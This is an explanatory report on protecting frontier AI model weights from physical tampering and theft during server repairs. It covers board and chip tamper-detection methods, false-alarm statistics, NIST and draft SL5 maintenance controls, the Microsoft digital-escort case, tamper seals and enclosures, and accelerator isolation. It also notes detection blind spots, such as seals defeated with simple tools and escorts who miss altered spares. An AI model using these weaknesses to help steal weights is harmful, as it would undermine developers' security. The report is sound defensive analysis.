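Chip imaging destroys the chip, so an owner can examine only a sample. This makes imaging a good check on a manufacturer but a very poor one on a repair visit. If a factory altered every chip in a batch, examining one chip thoroughly could be enough to find the tampering. If a technician altered one unit out of 10,000, destroying 100 units at random would have a 1% chance of including it.

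### Inspecting and measuring boards

Tampering during a repair is more likely to involve a circuit board, where the parts are much larger and ordinary X-rays are useful. American investigators relied on X-rays when they searched the Moscow embassy's typewriters. In Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick describes what a thorough inspection of a server board would involve. He estimates that such a board has at least ten components with firmware, a hundred other active chips and a thousand passive parts such as resistors.

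The inspector first makes a complete inventory and compares it with the manufacturer's most detailed records. The inspector then tests any unexpected parts electrically, removes and opens them, and compares them with known good ones. Finally, the inspector X-rays the whole board, compares the image with the layout diagram, and repeats the analysis for every remaining component, including passive ones.

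FitzPatrick estimates that such an inspection costs six or perhaps seven figures, and he tells most people who ask that they don't need one. Technicians may open six to 25 servers a day in a large cluster, and inspecting them all at $100,000 each would cost between $600,000 and $2.5 million a day. FitzPatrick also warns that a difference doesn't necessarily mean tampering, because manufacturers correct errors, documents go out of date, and factories switch to compatible parts when prices change. The next explanation to rule out is counterfeiting for profit, since counterfeit parts are far more common than spying devices.

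Electrical measurement is a cheaper way to compare boards. Every chip on a board gets its power through the power delivery network, which runs from the voltage regulators to the circuits inside the chips. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that the network's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency, and that each component affects how it varies. Adding or swapping a component should therefore change the impedance curve.

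In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) tried this on seven types of board. They measured each board at several points with the power off and compared the curves using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest lead that would let both reach the end. A board fails if its distance from the genuine boards is more than three standard deviations above the average distance between genuine boards.

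The test separated altered boards from genuine ones without error in most of the experiments. In one, the team made five genuine and five altered copies of a small development board. Measuring at a single point was 62–91% accurate, depending on the point, while combining measurements from any four points was 100% accurate. But five altered boards are a very small sample. A test that detects only 55% of altered boards would still catch all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

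In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested seven genuine computer motherboards from two production lines that used different versions of one transistor. They treated one line as counterfeit, and the test told the two lines apart perfectly. That is impressive sensitivity for a board with hundreds of components, but it also means the test would flag an innocent change of part.

Differences between batches caused errors on one board type. Two genuine boards had chips made in the same week, and a third had a chip made 12 weeks earlier. The third differed more from the other two than one of the altered boards did, so no single threshold could separate genuine boards from altered ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend recording separate references for each batch. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), which studies whether engineers could verify a board without any reference device, also names small manufacturing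 differences as a primary challenge.

Zhu and colleagues removed the main chip from each of five boards, soldered it back on and measured the boards again. The readings moved by a distance of 2.7 to 11.4, well below those boards' alarm threshold of about 100, so a legitimate repair of this kind would not have caused a false alarm. The small shifts also suggest that an owner who compares a board with its own earlier reading, instead of with other boards, could use a much lower threshold and detect smaller changes.

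Their method does not cover changes made only inside a chip. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes an impedance sensor built into one chip to check the other chips in the same package and the layer that connects them. This could suit AI accelerators, which combine several chips in one package. The owner would still have to trust the chip that contains the sensor.

### Radio waves inside the case

The tests so far take place on a workbench. Radio sensing can monitor a server while it works. Radio waves bounce around inside a closed metal case, and the pattern changes when something enters or moves. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas in a working Dell server and compared the signal with an earlier recording. If the signal strength at one frequency was *a* in the recording and is *b* now, the difference is:

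*d* = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

This is 0 if the two are equal and 0.2 if one is twice the other. Averaging *d* over all the frequencies gives a single number to compare with a threshold.

A robot imitated an intruder by repeatedly pushing a one-millimetre-thick needle four centimetres into the server's case, at 117 positions, over ten days. The server alternated between idle and full load, which changed its temperature and made detection harder. Before the trial, the researchers took 300 readings from the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

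Staat and colleagues report no false alarms because they chose the threshold so that no reading from the untouched server would exceed it. A server in daily use would need a threshold fixed in advance. The 117 positions were also all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions, and the researchers say that protecting the rest would take more antennas.

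In a follow-up, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) improved sensitivity by adding a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*). They proposed it because radio sensing alone has trouble with background noise, deliberate signal manipulation and legal limits on radio bandwidth. Neither team tested a liquid-cooled AI rack.

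An authorised repair also changes the inside of a server, so the owner has to record a new radio reference afterwards. If the technician left an implant behind, the new reference would include it. Radio sensing can therefore help detect when someone opens a server between repairs, and can trigger a response such as erasing keys, but it cannot show whether the technician tampered with the server during a repair. The monitor needs a battery, because Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a possible break-in.

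### Watching a GPU's own counters

The published work closest to AI hardware in use is *ShadowScope*, in which Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) monitored two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. They read the GPUs' built-in performance counters, which record events such as instructions executed and memory reads. GPU programs run thousands of operations at once and rarely take exactly the same time twice, so the team inserted markers that divide each program into short segments. They compared each segment with a trusted recording and raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

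| Attack | Average detection | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious input that takes over a GPU program | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs down | 100% | 4% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. On one fast program, the system detected 87% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 25% of normal runs, because the counters could not take enough readings while it ran. Running other programs on the same GPU also made the recordings less alike. Almusaddar and colleagues propose extra circuitry inside the GPU that would take readings more often but slow programs by 4.6% on average.

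None of the four attacks involved physical tampering. The study assumes a remote attacker with no special privileges and counters that nobody has altered. After a suspicious repair, that second assumption is in doubt because the counters are part of the GPU being tested. Measuring the GPU's power with an external instrument would avoid this problem, but Almusaddar and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Even on small devices, the useful part of the signal can be less than a thousandth of the noise, and a GPU mixes the activity of thousands of operations.

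More recent research on accelerators has not filled this gap. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways to use AI to check hardware for security problems, motivated mainly by AI accelerators. Such checks can help a chip company find design flaws, but an operator with a repaired board needs a test of the finished product. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for comprehensive component testing that includes counterfeit detection, physical inspection and tamper detection. But an AI company following the draft would find few published detection rates to help it choose between tests.

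### One altered board in 10,000

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose an owner has 10,000 boards and one of them is altered. The test flags 99% of altered boards and 1% of unaltered ones, which is better than most of the results above. It will probably flag the altered board, along with about 100 of the 9,999 others. The chance that a flagged board is the altered one is:

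(0.99 × 1) ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. An engineer who announced the discovery of an implant after one failed test would be wrong 99 times in 100.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. The table shows what would happen if the owner ran further tests, each with the same error rates, on the boards that had failed so far.

| Tests failed | Altered boards expected | Unaltered boards expected | Chance that a board is altered |
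|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Two | 0.98 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Three | 0.97 | 0.01 | 99% |

At $100,000 per board, fully inspecting the boards that failed one test would cost about $10 million, while inspecting only those that failed two would cost about $200,000.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose half of the 100 false alarms came from boards with a different batch of some component, and the second test reacted to the same difference. About 50 unaltered boards would then fail both tests, and a board that failed both would have only a 2% chance of having been altered. Repeating the same test makes this problem worse, because it removes random noise but repeats every error caused by a poor reference. An owner learns more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a power trace and an impedance measurement, with references from different batches.

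Tests also differ in which changes they can detect. A trojan inside a chip might affect a power trace without noticeably changing the board's impedance. If the owner cleared every board that failed a power test but then passed an impedance test, a board with this trojan could go back into service. Passing the second test is informative only if that test can detect the kind of change that made the board fail the first one.

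The same applies to boards that pass the first test. In the example, the chance that such a board is altered falls from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. But the 99% detection rate holds only for the kinds of tampering used to measure it, and a pass proves nothing about changes the test cannot detect.

The owner could keep all 101 or so flagged boards, about 1% of its hardware, away from model weights without establishing whether each one was tampered with, and could inspect a few of them closely. Accusing a technician or a supplier would require much stronger evidence than setting a board aside.

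### Choosing a test after a repair

| Method | What it can reveal | Does it destroy the part? | Time per unit | Use after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or emission traces | Changes that affect the test workload | No | Minutes on a microcontroller | Good, with up-to-date references |
| Electron microscope images | Added or replaced cells in a chip | Yes | 26–58 hours for one or two square millimetres | Only for parts already withdrawn |
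| Full board inspection with X-rays | Unexpected components and wiring | Yes, if thorough | Days to weeks | Only for highly suspicious boards |
| Power network measurement | Added, swapped or counterfeit parts on a board | No | 15 readings for five measuring points | Good, especially with an earlier reading of the same board |
| Radio sensing | Objects that enter a closed case | No | Under a second per reading | Poor for the repair itself, good for the period after it |
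| GPU performance counters | Programs that run in an unexpected way | No | Continuous | Poor, because the suspect GPU supplies the readings |

Testing every machine that returns from repair is much more manageable than testing a whole fleet. At 2,300 to 9,100 server openings a year, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise 23 to 91 false alarms a year, or at most about two a week. Altered machines may also be more common among repaired servers than in the fleet as a whole, in which case each alarm would be more likely to indicate a real alteration.

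The most promising approach is to compare each board with its own earlier measurements. The owner would measure the board's power network and record a power trace before the board first enters service, then repeat both after every repair. This avoids most of the manufacturing variation that makes boards hard to compare with one another. Someone other than the technician should take the measurements and keep the earlier readings, because anyone who could edit them could hide a change.

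The comparison would be less clear when the repair replaced a part, since the new part brings its own variation. The tester could then compare the board's readings with the range from other boards that had the same replacement. Ageing would also shift the readings over the years. Zhu and colleagues' soldering experiment is encouraging, but it involved five small boards and a repeat measurement after one careful operation. An AI company could test how well the method works on its own hardware quite cheaply, by measuring a few hundred servers before and after ordinary repairs and having a separate team alter some of them without telling the testers which.

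## How should repair work be controlled?

No test finds every kind of tampering, so an operator also has to make it hard to tamper with a machine during a repair. The usual baseline is NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which includes a family of 28 controls for maintenance. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists all 28 in *Maintenance (MA)* and requires 12 of them in the most demanding of its three classes.

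The controls set requirements for operators but often leave the details to them. An operator decides, for example, who may approve removing equipment and what data staff must erase first. Two operators can therefore both comply while handling the same repair very differently.

The draft SL5 standard is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of controls. It covers ten families, including physical protection, personnel and supply chains, but not maintenance. Thiergart and colleagues call it a partial overlay, limited to measures that take years to prepare. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline. The existing maintenance controls will therefore probably apply at SL5, but the draft does not yet adapt them to AI servers.

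| Stage of a repair | NIST maintenance controls | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Approve and record every job, on site or remote | Two people authorise operations that involve protected weights or their keys |
| Entry | Keep a list of authorised people and companies | Interlocking doors, and two cleared people present at all times |
| Supervision | Qualified escorts for people without clearance | An escort with the highest clearance, and a log, for every visitor |
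| Tools | Approve, inspect and monitor them | Only tested and signed code runs on machines that hold weights |
| Removed parts | Approve the removal and erase data first | No specific addition |
| Return to service | Check every control that the repair could have affected | Test a sample of new accelerators and inspect critical parts periodically |

### From the ticket to the rack

A repair should start with a ticket that names the machine, the fault, the part to replace and the people who may do the work. If monitoring software reports the fault and a scheduler picks the technician, a corrupt technician cannot easily choose which machine to open. No one person should be able to report a fault, approve the repair and carry it out.

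The ticket can also control access. Google opens its secure rack enclosures only to staff with a business reason to be there, and their permission expires after a set time. An operator can similarly link tickets to its key server, so that approving a ticket stops the release of weights to that machine.

Staff then move the work to another machine and switch this one off. If the technician has no clearance, NIST's controls also call for erasing any memory that loses its contents without power and removing or disconnecting the drives. FedRAMP requires these precautions only in its top class, and the class below requires only an escort. A GB200 compute tray has one boot drive and four cache drives to remove. Taking them out is a small job, and they are the parts most likely to hold a full copy of the weights. If a fault appears only while the machine is running, staff can reproduce it using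 a model of no value.

The draft SL5 standard puts these machines in "Red Zones", rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. People enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. The intelligence standards require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is accessible outside locked containers, which seems the closest match to a running server. That would be fast enough to interrupt an installation that took half an hour, the time NSA engineers estimated for a typewriter bug.

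The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones and allows no connection to outside networks, so a manufacturer's engineer cannot log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and a technician cannot video-call the manufacturer from beside the rack. These rules remove a route for remote attacks, but they probably mean more visits by outside engineers. A radio tamper sensor like the one Staat and colleagues tested would presumably need an exemption from the wireless ban.

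Some maintenance workers service equipment near the servers rather than the servers themselves. If they work without an escort, an optional NIST control requires them to have the same access authorisation as people who repair the servers. None of FedRAMP's three classes includes this control, but an AI operator should adopt it because people who maintain liquid cooling and power equipment work right beside the trays.

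### Two people at the machine

Under the draft SL5 standard, only people with the highest of its five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and holders of the second-highest clearance, needs a constant escort who has the highest clearance, and the operator logs everything they do. Read literally, these rules require three people for a visit by one outside engineer.

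How much a second person helps depends on what that person does. Let *p* be the chance that any one worker is corrupt, and let *m* be the chance that an honest colleague misses the tampering. If one person works and the other only watches, the chance of unnoticed tampering is:

*p*(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*²

The last term covers the case in which both are corrupt. If both people handle the machine, either of them can tamper with it, and the chance becomes:

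2*p*(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*²

The table applies these formulas to 9,100 repairs a year, the higher of the earlier estimates for 100,000 accelerators. For illustration, it assumes that one worker in 1,000 is corrupt and always tampers.

| Arrangement | Unnoticed cases a year if colleagues miss half | If colleagues miss one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Two people, both handling the machine | 9.1 | 1.8 |
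| Two people, one only watching | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Having two people work on the machine is no safer than having one if each would miss half of the other's tampering, because twice as many people could tamper. One of them should therefore only observe, without touching the machine, and should know what the repair ought to look like.

The formulas also assume that the operator pairs people at random. Two corrupt colleagues who can arrange to work together defeat the rule. NIST's guidance suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

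Vetting makes corrupt workers rarer, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can do it well enough. Their draft calls for a detailed background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, interviews for the two highest levels, and rescreening every 13 months at the top level. They leave open whether SL5 would require government help with vetting.

### What Microsoft's escorts could see

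The best public evidence about escorts comes from remote maintenance. In 2025, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people with access to its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". An engineer described the job in a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system.

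Many escorts could not judge what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. A current escort told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

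Microsoft replied that escorts had specific training, that foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal review checked requests. A former vice president who helped to develop the system pointed to its audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson, defending the system more modestly, said that an escort cannot stop an engineer from doing harm but does provide "a recording and a witness". The current escort expected that someone would eventually discover a malicious update, but did not know whether this would happen before it did damage.

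ProPublica found no proof that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, so the case shows weak supervision rather than a known breach. ProPublica later reported that the Pentagon had nonetheless sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation.

NIST's controls already required escorts to be technically qualified, but Microsoft's arrangement met the clearance requirement much better than the skills requirement. This was not obvious from a security plan Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department. According to ProPublica, the plan described escorted access for unscreened staff but did not mention that some of them were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

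In September 2025, the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff in China for this work and required escorts to understand the technology they supervise. Logs must now identify the escort and the person escorted, and record the commands run and settings changed (ProPublica).

Hands-on repair is easier to supervise in one way, because an observer can see which tray and part the technician touches. But logs can't record hand movements as exactly as typed commands. An escort in a data hall should therefore have a list of the permitted steps, parts and tools, and the authority to stop the work. Video of the open tray would let a more skilled reviewer check the repair later. A good escort can catch a technician who opens the wrong machine or adds something unexpected, but won't notice altered hardware or firmware in a spare that looks exactly like the right one.

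### Tools and spare parts

A technician's laptop, test software and update files can bring malicious code into a server or carry data out. Under the NIST controls, operators approve each tool, inspect it for unauthorised changes and check diagnostic media for malicious code. A tool that might hold the operator's data must stay on site unless staff confirm that it holds none, wipe or destroy it, or get explicit permission to remove it.

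It is simpler for the operator to own the tools. If visiting engineers use laptops and test equipment that never leave the data centre, staff don't have to inspect a new device at every visit.

The draft SL5 standard goes further for machines that hold weights, which may run only software that the operator has tested and signed. Nobody may write code on them interactively, so a vendor's engineer could not write a diagnostic script on the spot. Before a difficult diagnosis, the operator would have to remove the machine from the protected network and treat it as untrusted until it had passed every readmission check.

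Spare parts need a record from delivery to installation. In commentary reproduced in grokify's *MA*, NIST recommends that maintenance records include the date and time, a description of the work, the names of the technician and the escort, and the parts removed or replaced. NIST also recommends that operators consider the supply-chain risks of replacement parts. For an AI server, staff should update the firmware inventory and the list of approved chips at the same time.

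The storeroom should issue a part only against a ticket, and someone other than the technician should choose the unit. A supplier or technician who has altered a spare then cannot control which machine receives it. At the end of the job, the number of parts issued should equal the number installed plus the number returned unused. This count might have exposed the New Hampshire thefts much sooner.

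### What happens to the old part

Drives need the most care of any removed part, because a failed drive may still hold model weights but be too damaged to run an erase command.

NIST requires explicit approval before equipment leaves for repair, and the operator must first erase whatever data its own policy specifies. According to its *Security posture*, the AI cloud company Lambda wipes every drive in a private cluster when a customer's contract ends. It wipes them to the "purge" level of NIST's guidelines on erasing media, which is meant to prevent recovery even in a well-equipped laboratory. If a drive fails during a contract and the operator can't confirm that a wipe worked, the operator should destroy the drive on site and give up any warranty refund.

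Destroying accelerators as well would cost far more and protect much less, because their main memory is empty once the power is off. If 2,300 to 9,100 repairs a year each replaced one accelerator, at an assumed price of $30,000, the operator would destroy $69 million to $273 million of hardware annually. It makes more sense to take the replaced accelerators off the list of approved chips, return most of them for repair and keep a small random sample for examination.

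A part that comes back from a workshop needs the same checks as a new part from an unknown supplier, even if its serial number matches. NIST has an optional control that restricts repairs to trusted facilities, but no FedRAMP class requires it. Operators that send whole trays away for repair should consider adopting it.

### Letting a machine back in

After a repair, NIST requires the operator to check every security control that the work could have affected. For an AI server, these include firmware, secure boot, memory protection, the IOMMU and attestation. Someone other than the person who did the repair should approve the server's return to service.

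IBM's *How well do you know your hypervisor and firmware* describes a similar check for new cloud servers. IBM keeps a specification for each type of server and compares the physical parts and firmware with it before the server joins the fleet. If the parts don't match, staff set the server aside for inspection. The same comparison would work after a repair, with any permitted difference explained in the ticket.

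Apple has published one of the most detailed procedures for AI servers. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and customers' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

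This procedure has two strengths that other operators could copy. The factory images give inspectors a reference for that particular server. The certificate makes the inspection a technical barrier, because an uninspected server receives no data, however urgently someone wants it back in service. An operator could extend this to repairs by cancelling the certificate whenever a server is opened and issuing a new one only after new images and checks.

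Independent auditors examine how Apple prepares and continues to verify these servers, but they do not evaluate the AI services themselves. In 2026, Apple began using Google's data centres too. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple records all the Google hardware in its fleet in a ledger whose existing entries cannot be changed. Components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, so a technician who replaced one security chip would still face a check by the other. Apple said it would phase in these protections over the summer.

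Apple designed its system to protect users' data, which is easier in one respect than protecting model weights. The system prevents anyone from steering a chosen user's requests to a particular server, so a compromised server exposes only a small, random share of requests. But a server that runs a frontier model may hold all of the model's weights, so a thief may need to compromise only that server to steal them.

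The draft SL5 standard calls for operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling suits a large delivery, where a design fault would affect every unit. Repairs bring in only a few accelerators a day, so the operator can test them all.

The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, but it doesn't say how often. With yearly inspections, even a perfect test would leave an implant in place for six months on average before it was found. NIST's wording also allows inspections at random or after a warning sign, and it would be sensible to inspect hardware when it returns from an outside workshop.

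### Seals and enclosures

Once a machine is back in service, a tamper-evident seal or case can show whether anyone opens it before the next approved repair, because tampering leaves marks or damage that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect an intrusion and reacts at once, usually by erasing cryptographic keys.

Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build, since they probably need no battery. They suggest borrowing from the monitoring of nuclear materials, which relies on seals and continuous video, but note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. In years of independent tests, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated a wide range of commercial and government seals quickly with simple tools.

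A weak seal can still be useful to an outside verifier. Suppose inspectors notice only 20% of the seals that someone has defeated. They would probably miss one altered server, but if someone had altered 20 and each inspection were independent, the chance of noticing at least one would be:

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

An owner guarding weights gets much less from the same seal, because an inspector may find the damage only after the weights have gone.

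A tamper-responsive enclosure can act in time. One common design runs a fine conductor through the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone makes a hole. Another derives the secret key from the wall's physical properties, so damaging the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne explain that this second design needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. They also suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, so that staff can investigate any that stop signaling.

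These enclosures are difficult to use with AI hardware because it needs so much cooling. Banks and governments already use sealed security modules, but a B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cold plate has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cold plate, either coolant pipes have to pass through its wall or a heat exchanger has to carry the heat across it.

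According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the current sealed devices from IBM and Private Machines, although researchers broke an older IBM device. They think states can probably compromise even the best enclosures and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The draft SL5 standard calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including its computing cores, but lets the operator choose the mechanism.

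The response to a tamper alarm has to allow for false alarms. In a cluster of 12,500 eight-GPU servers, one false alarm per server every 100 years would mean 125 a year. If each alarm only erased keys, staff would have two or three extra servers a week to inspect and restore. If each alarm permanently disabled the server's accelerators, the operator would lose 1,000 GPUs a year, or 1% of the cluster. Permanent disablement makes sense mainly where the owner might cheat. Google uses milder responses in its own data centres, where a machine that detects suspicious physical changes can stop its services, wipe data or disconnect from the network (Google, 2024).

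A technician has to open the enclosure to carry out an approved repair, so somebody must be able to switch off its tamper response. If the technician can do that alone, the enclosure gives little protection against them. The operator should erase the keys first, require two other people to authorise the opening, and have someone else apply and record the new seal.

### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

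Petrie and Aarne point out that larger enclosures are probably faster to develop, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular accelerator and can follow standard tray or rack sizes. However, a larger enclosure has more surface to protect and more parts that can fail, and one breach exposes more accelerators.

The table uses the rate of GPU and GPU memory faults from Meta's Llama 3 training, 0.091 per GPU per year. Also counting failures of drives, network cards and cooling would shorten the intervals for trays and racks.

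| Sealed unit | GPUs inside | Average time between GPU faults | Chance of a year without one | Working GPUs sealed in with the faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 11 years | 91% | 0 |
| GB200 tray | 4 | 2.8 years | 70% | 3 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 56 days | 0.1% | 71 |

A chip package can stay sealed for its whole life. When it fails, a technician replaces the whole package without discarding any working GPUs. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker would probably need advanced laboratory equipment to tamper with circuits inside the chip. But the seal does not cover the board around the package, where a technician could still add or swap parts.

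An operator could not throw away every faulty tray unopened. At 9,100 faults a year, that would waste about 27,300 working GPUs, more than a quarter of the cluster. The operator needs a trusted workshop that can open trays, repair them and reseal them. Technicians in the data hall would then only swap sealed trays, which is quick and easy to supervise. Most of the risk would move to one room with better cameras and a smaller staff.

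A sealed rack can avoid frequent openings only if it contains spare GPUs. If every fault permanently disabled one GPU, a rack with eight spares among its 72 GPUs would have about a 79% chance of getting through a year without running out of spares. Petrie and Aarne think spare capacity is easier to arrange in a rack like NVIDIA's, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in Google's TPU networks, where a failed chip leaves a hole in the grid.

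The alternative is to open racks on a schedule. Let λ be the yearly fault rate per GPU, *T* the time between openings in years, and *D* the part of a year that the rack is out of service for each opening. If failed GPUs stay idle until the next opening, the share of computing lost is about:

λ*T* ÷ 2 + *D* ÷ *T*

The first part is the average share of GPUs waiting for repair, and the second is the time when the whole rack is off. If each opening takes one day, the loss is lowest when the operator opens each rack about every three months.

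| When staff open a rack | Openings a year, 100,000 GPUs | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| After every GPU fault | 9,100 | 1.8% |
| Every three months | 5,600 | 2.2% |
| Once a year | 1,400 | 4.8% |

Quarterly openings would cut visits by nearly 40% and lose only an extra 0.4% of the cluster's computing. Yearly openings would cut visits by about 85%, but the operator would lose the work of almost 5,000 GPUs. For a developer worried mainly about theft, sealed trays and a trusted workshop look better than sealed racks, because each fault takes far less working hardware offline.

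### What the controls cost

Careful supervision is cheap compared with the hardware. If every repair takes two hours at the machine and needs three people instead of one, 25 repairs a day would add 100 hours of work a day, or about 20 full-time jobs. At an assumed $200,000 per job, that is $4 million a year, while 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each cost $3 billion.

Keeping each repaired server out of service for one more day would idle about 200 GPUs at any time, or 0.2% of the cluster. An operator can easily justify that day for firmware checks, electrical measurements and an independent review. If the same delay stopped a whole 72-GPU rack, it would idle 1.8% of the cluster, so staff should be able to isolate a suspect tray while the rest of the rack keeps working.

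Thorough physical inspection is expensive. At $100,000 per server, inspecting a random 5% of 9,100 repaired servers would cost about $46 million a year. Even if inspection never missed an implant, a technician who altered one server would have a 95% chance of escaping detection, and one who altered ten would have a 60% chance. The operator should therefore reserve full inspections for servers with unexplained differences.

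Staffing may limit an operator more than money does. Every site would need at least two people on each repair shift who hold the highest clearance and understand the hardware well enough to notice something wrong. Such people are rare, and if repairs have to wait for them, managers will be tempted to make exceptions. A key server that releases weights only to inspected machines makes those exceptions much harder to grant.

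## What follows for keeping model weights secret?

A key server that withholds weights from uninspected machines protects only the copies it controls. A frontier model exists in many copies, and each becomes readable somewhere on its way to the chips that use it. Having fewer of these places reduces what someone with physical access to a machine can steal.

### The path of the weights

During training, the weights are in the accelerators' memory and change after every step. The software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to drives so that the job can restart after a fault. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model. When training ends, the developer copies the model to the clusters that will run it. Each server reads the weights from a drive or the network, passes them through host memory and loads a portion of them into each accelerator.

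| Where the weights are | Usual protection | Value against a person at the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drives and backups | Drive encryption | High if the key stays elsewhere, none if it leaves with the drive |
| Network between servers | Encryption | High, though the servers at each end are weaker |
| Host memory | None, or confidential computing | Low, because the 2025 physical tests defeated it with cheap equipment |
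| Link from host to accelerator | Confidential computing | Depends on the host, which shares the keys |
| Links between accelerators | Encryption, on newer models | High where the operator has turned it on |
| Accelerator memory | The sealed chip package | Fairly high, because opening it takes a laboratory and may destroy the chip |

Some copies of the weights may never have been in a guarded data hall. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to scale this back.

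Ordinary audits may not find such copies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used standards were not written for AI training. One gap it lists is that they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. An operator could therefore pass an audit without knowing how many checkpoints it has. The US government has begun to look at these gaps in NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published in July. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary of the draft, lists insiders and weaknesses in firmware and accelerators among the threats.

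### Accelerators that exclude the host

The draft SL5 standard deals with the weakness of host memory by removing the host from the set of trusted parts. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control its own protected memory, so that even someone with full control of the host cannot read it. The weights would reach the chip like this:

1. The accelerator sends an attestation to whoever holds the weights, signed with a key that the host cannot read.
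2. The sender encrypts the weights for that accelerator. The host passes them on but cannot decrypt them.
3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it is about to use, then decrypts the weights there.
4. After the computation, the accelerator encrypts whatever has to leave, and only then lets the host read that memory again.

Accelerators that share a model also have to identify one another directly and encrypt everything they exchange. A technician who tampered with the host processor, its memory, the BMC or a cable would then get only encrypted data. The remaining target would be the accelerator itself, which is why the draft requires it to have tamper protection.

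Even a perfectly isolated accelerator could leak weights if it ran the wrong program, so the draft allows only signed code. That may not be enough, because a compromised host could combine individually harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This approach doesn't require the chip manufacturer's help but may make the developer's software more complicated.

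Current commercial accelerators do not meet these requirements, according to the draft. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment, and manufacturers' threat models do not cover physical attacks. Vera Rubin's encrypted links meet one requirement, but link encryption alone does not exclude the host.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the same two approaches in a paper on confidential inference (running a trained model inside protected hardware). One builds the protection into the accelerator, and the other extends it from the host processor. The first protects much better against a technician, but developers cannot add it to chips they already own and have to request it during chip design. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their goal of making SL5 possible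 by 2028 or 2029.

### A limit on outgoing data

The draft also provides a backstop in case the other protections fail. Machines that handle weights belong in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. If *S* is the size of the weights in bytes and *B* is the limit in bits per second, sending them all out takes:

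*t* = 8*S* ÷ *B*

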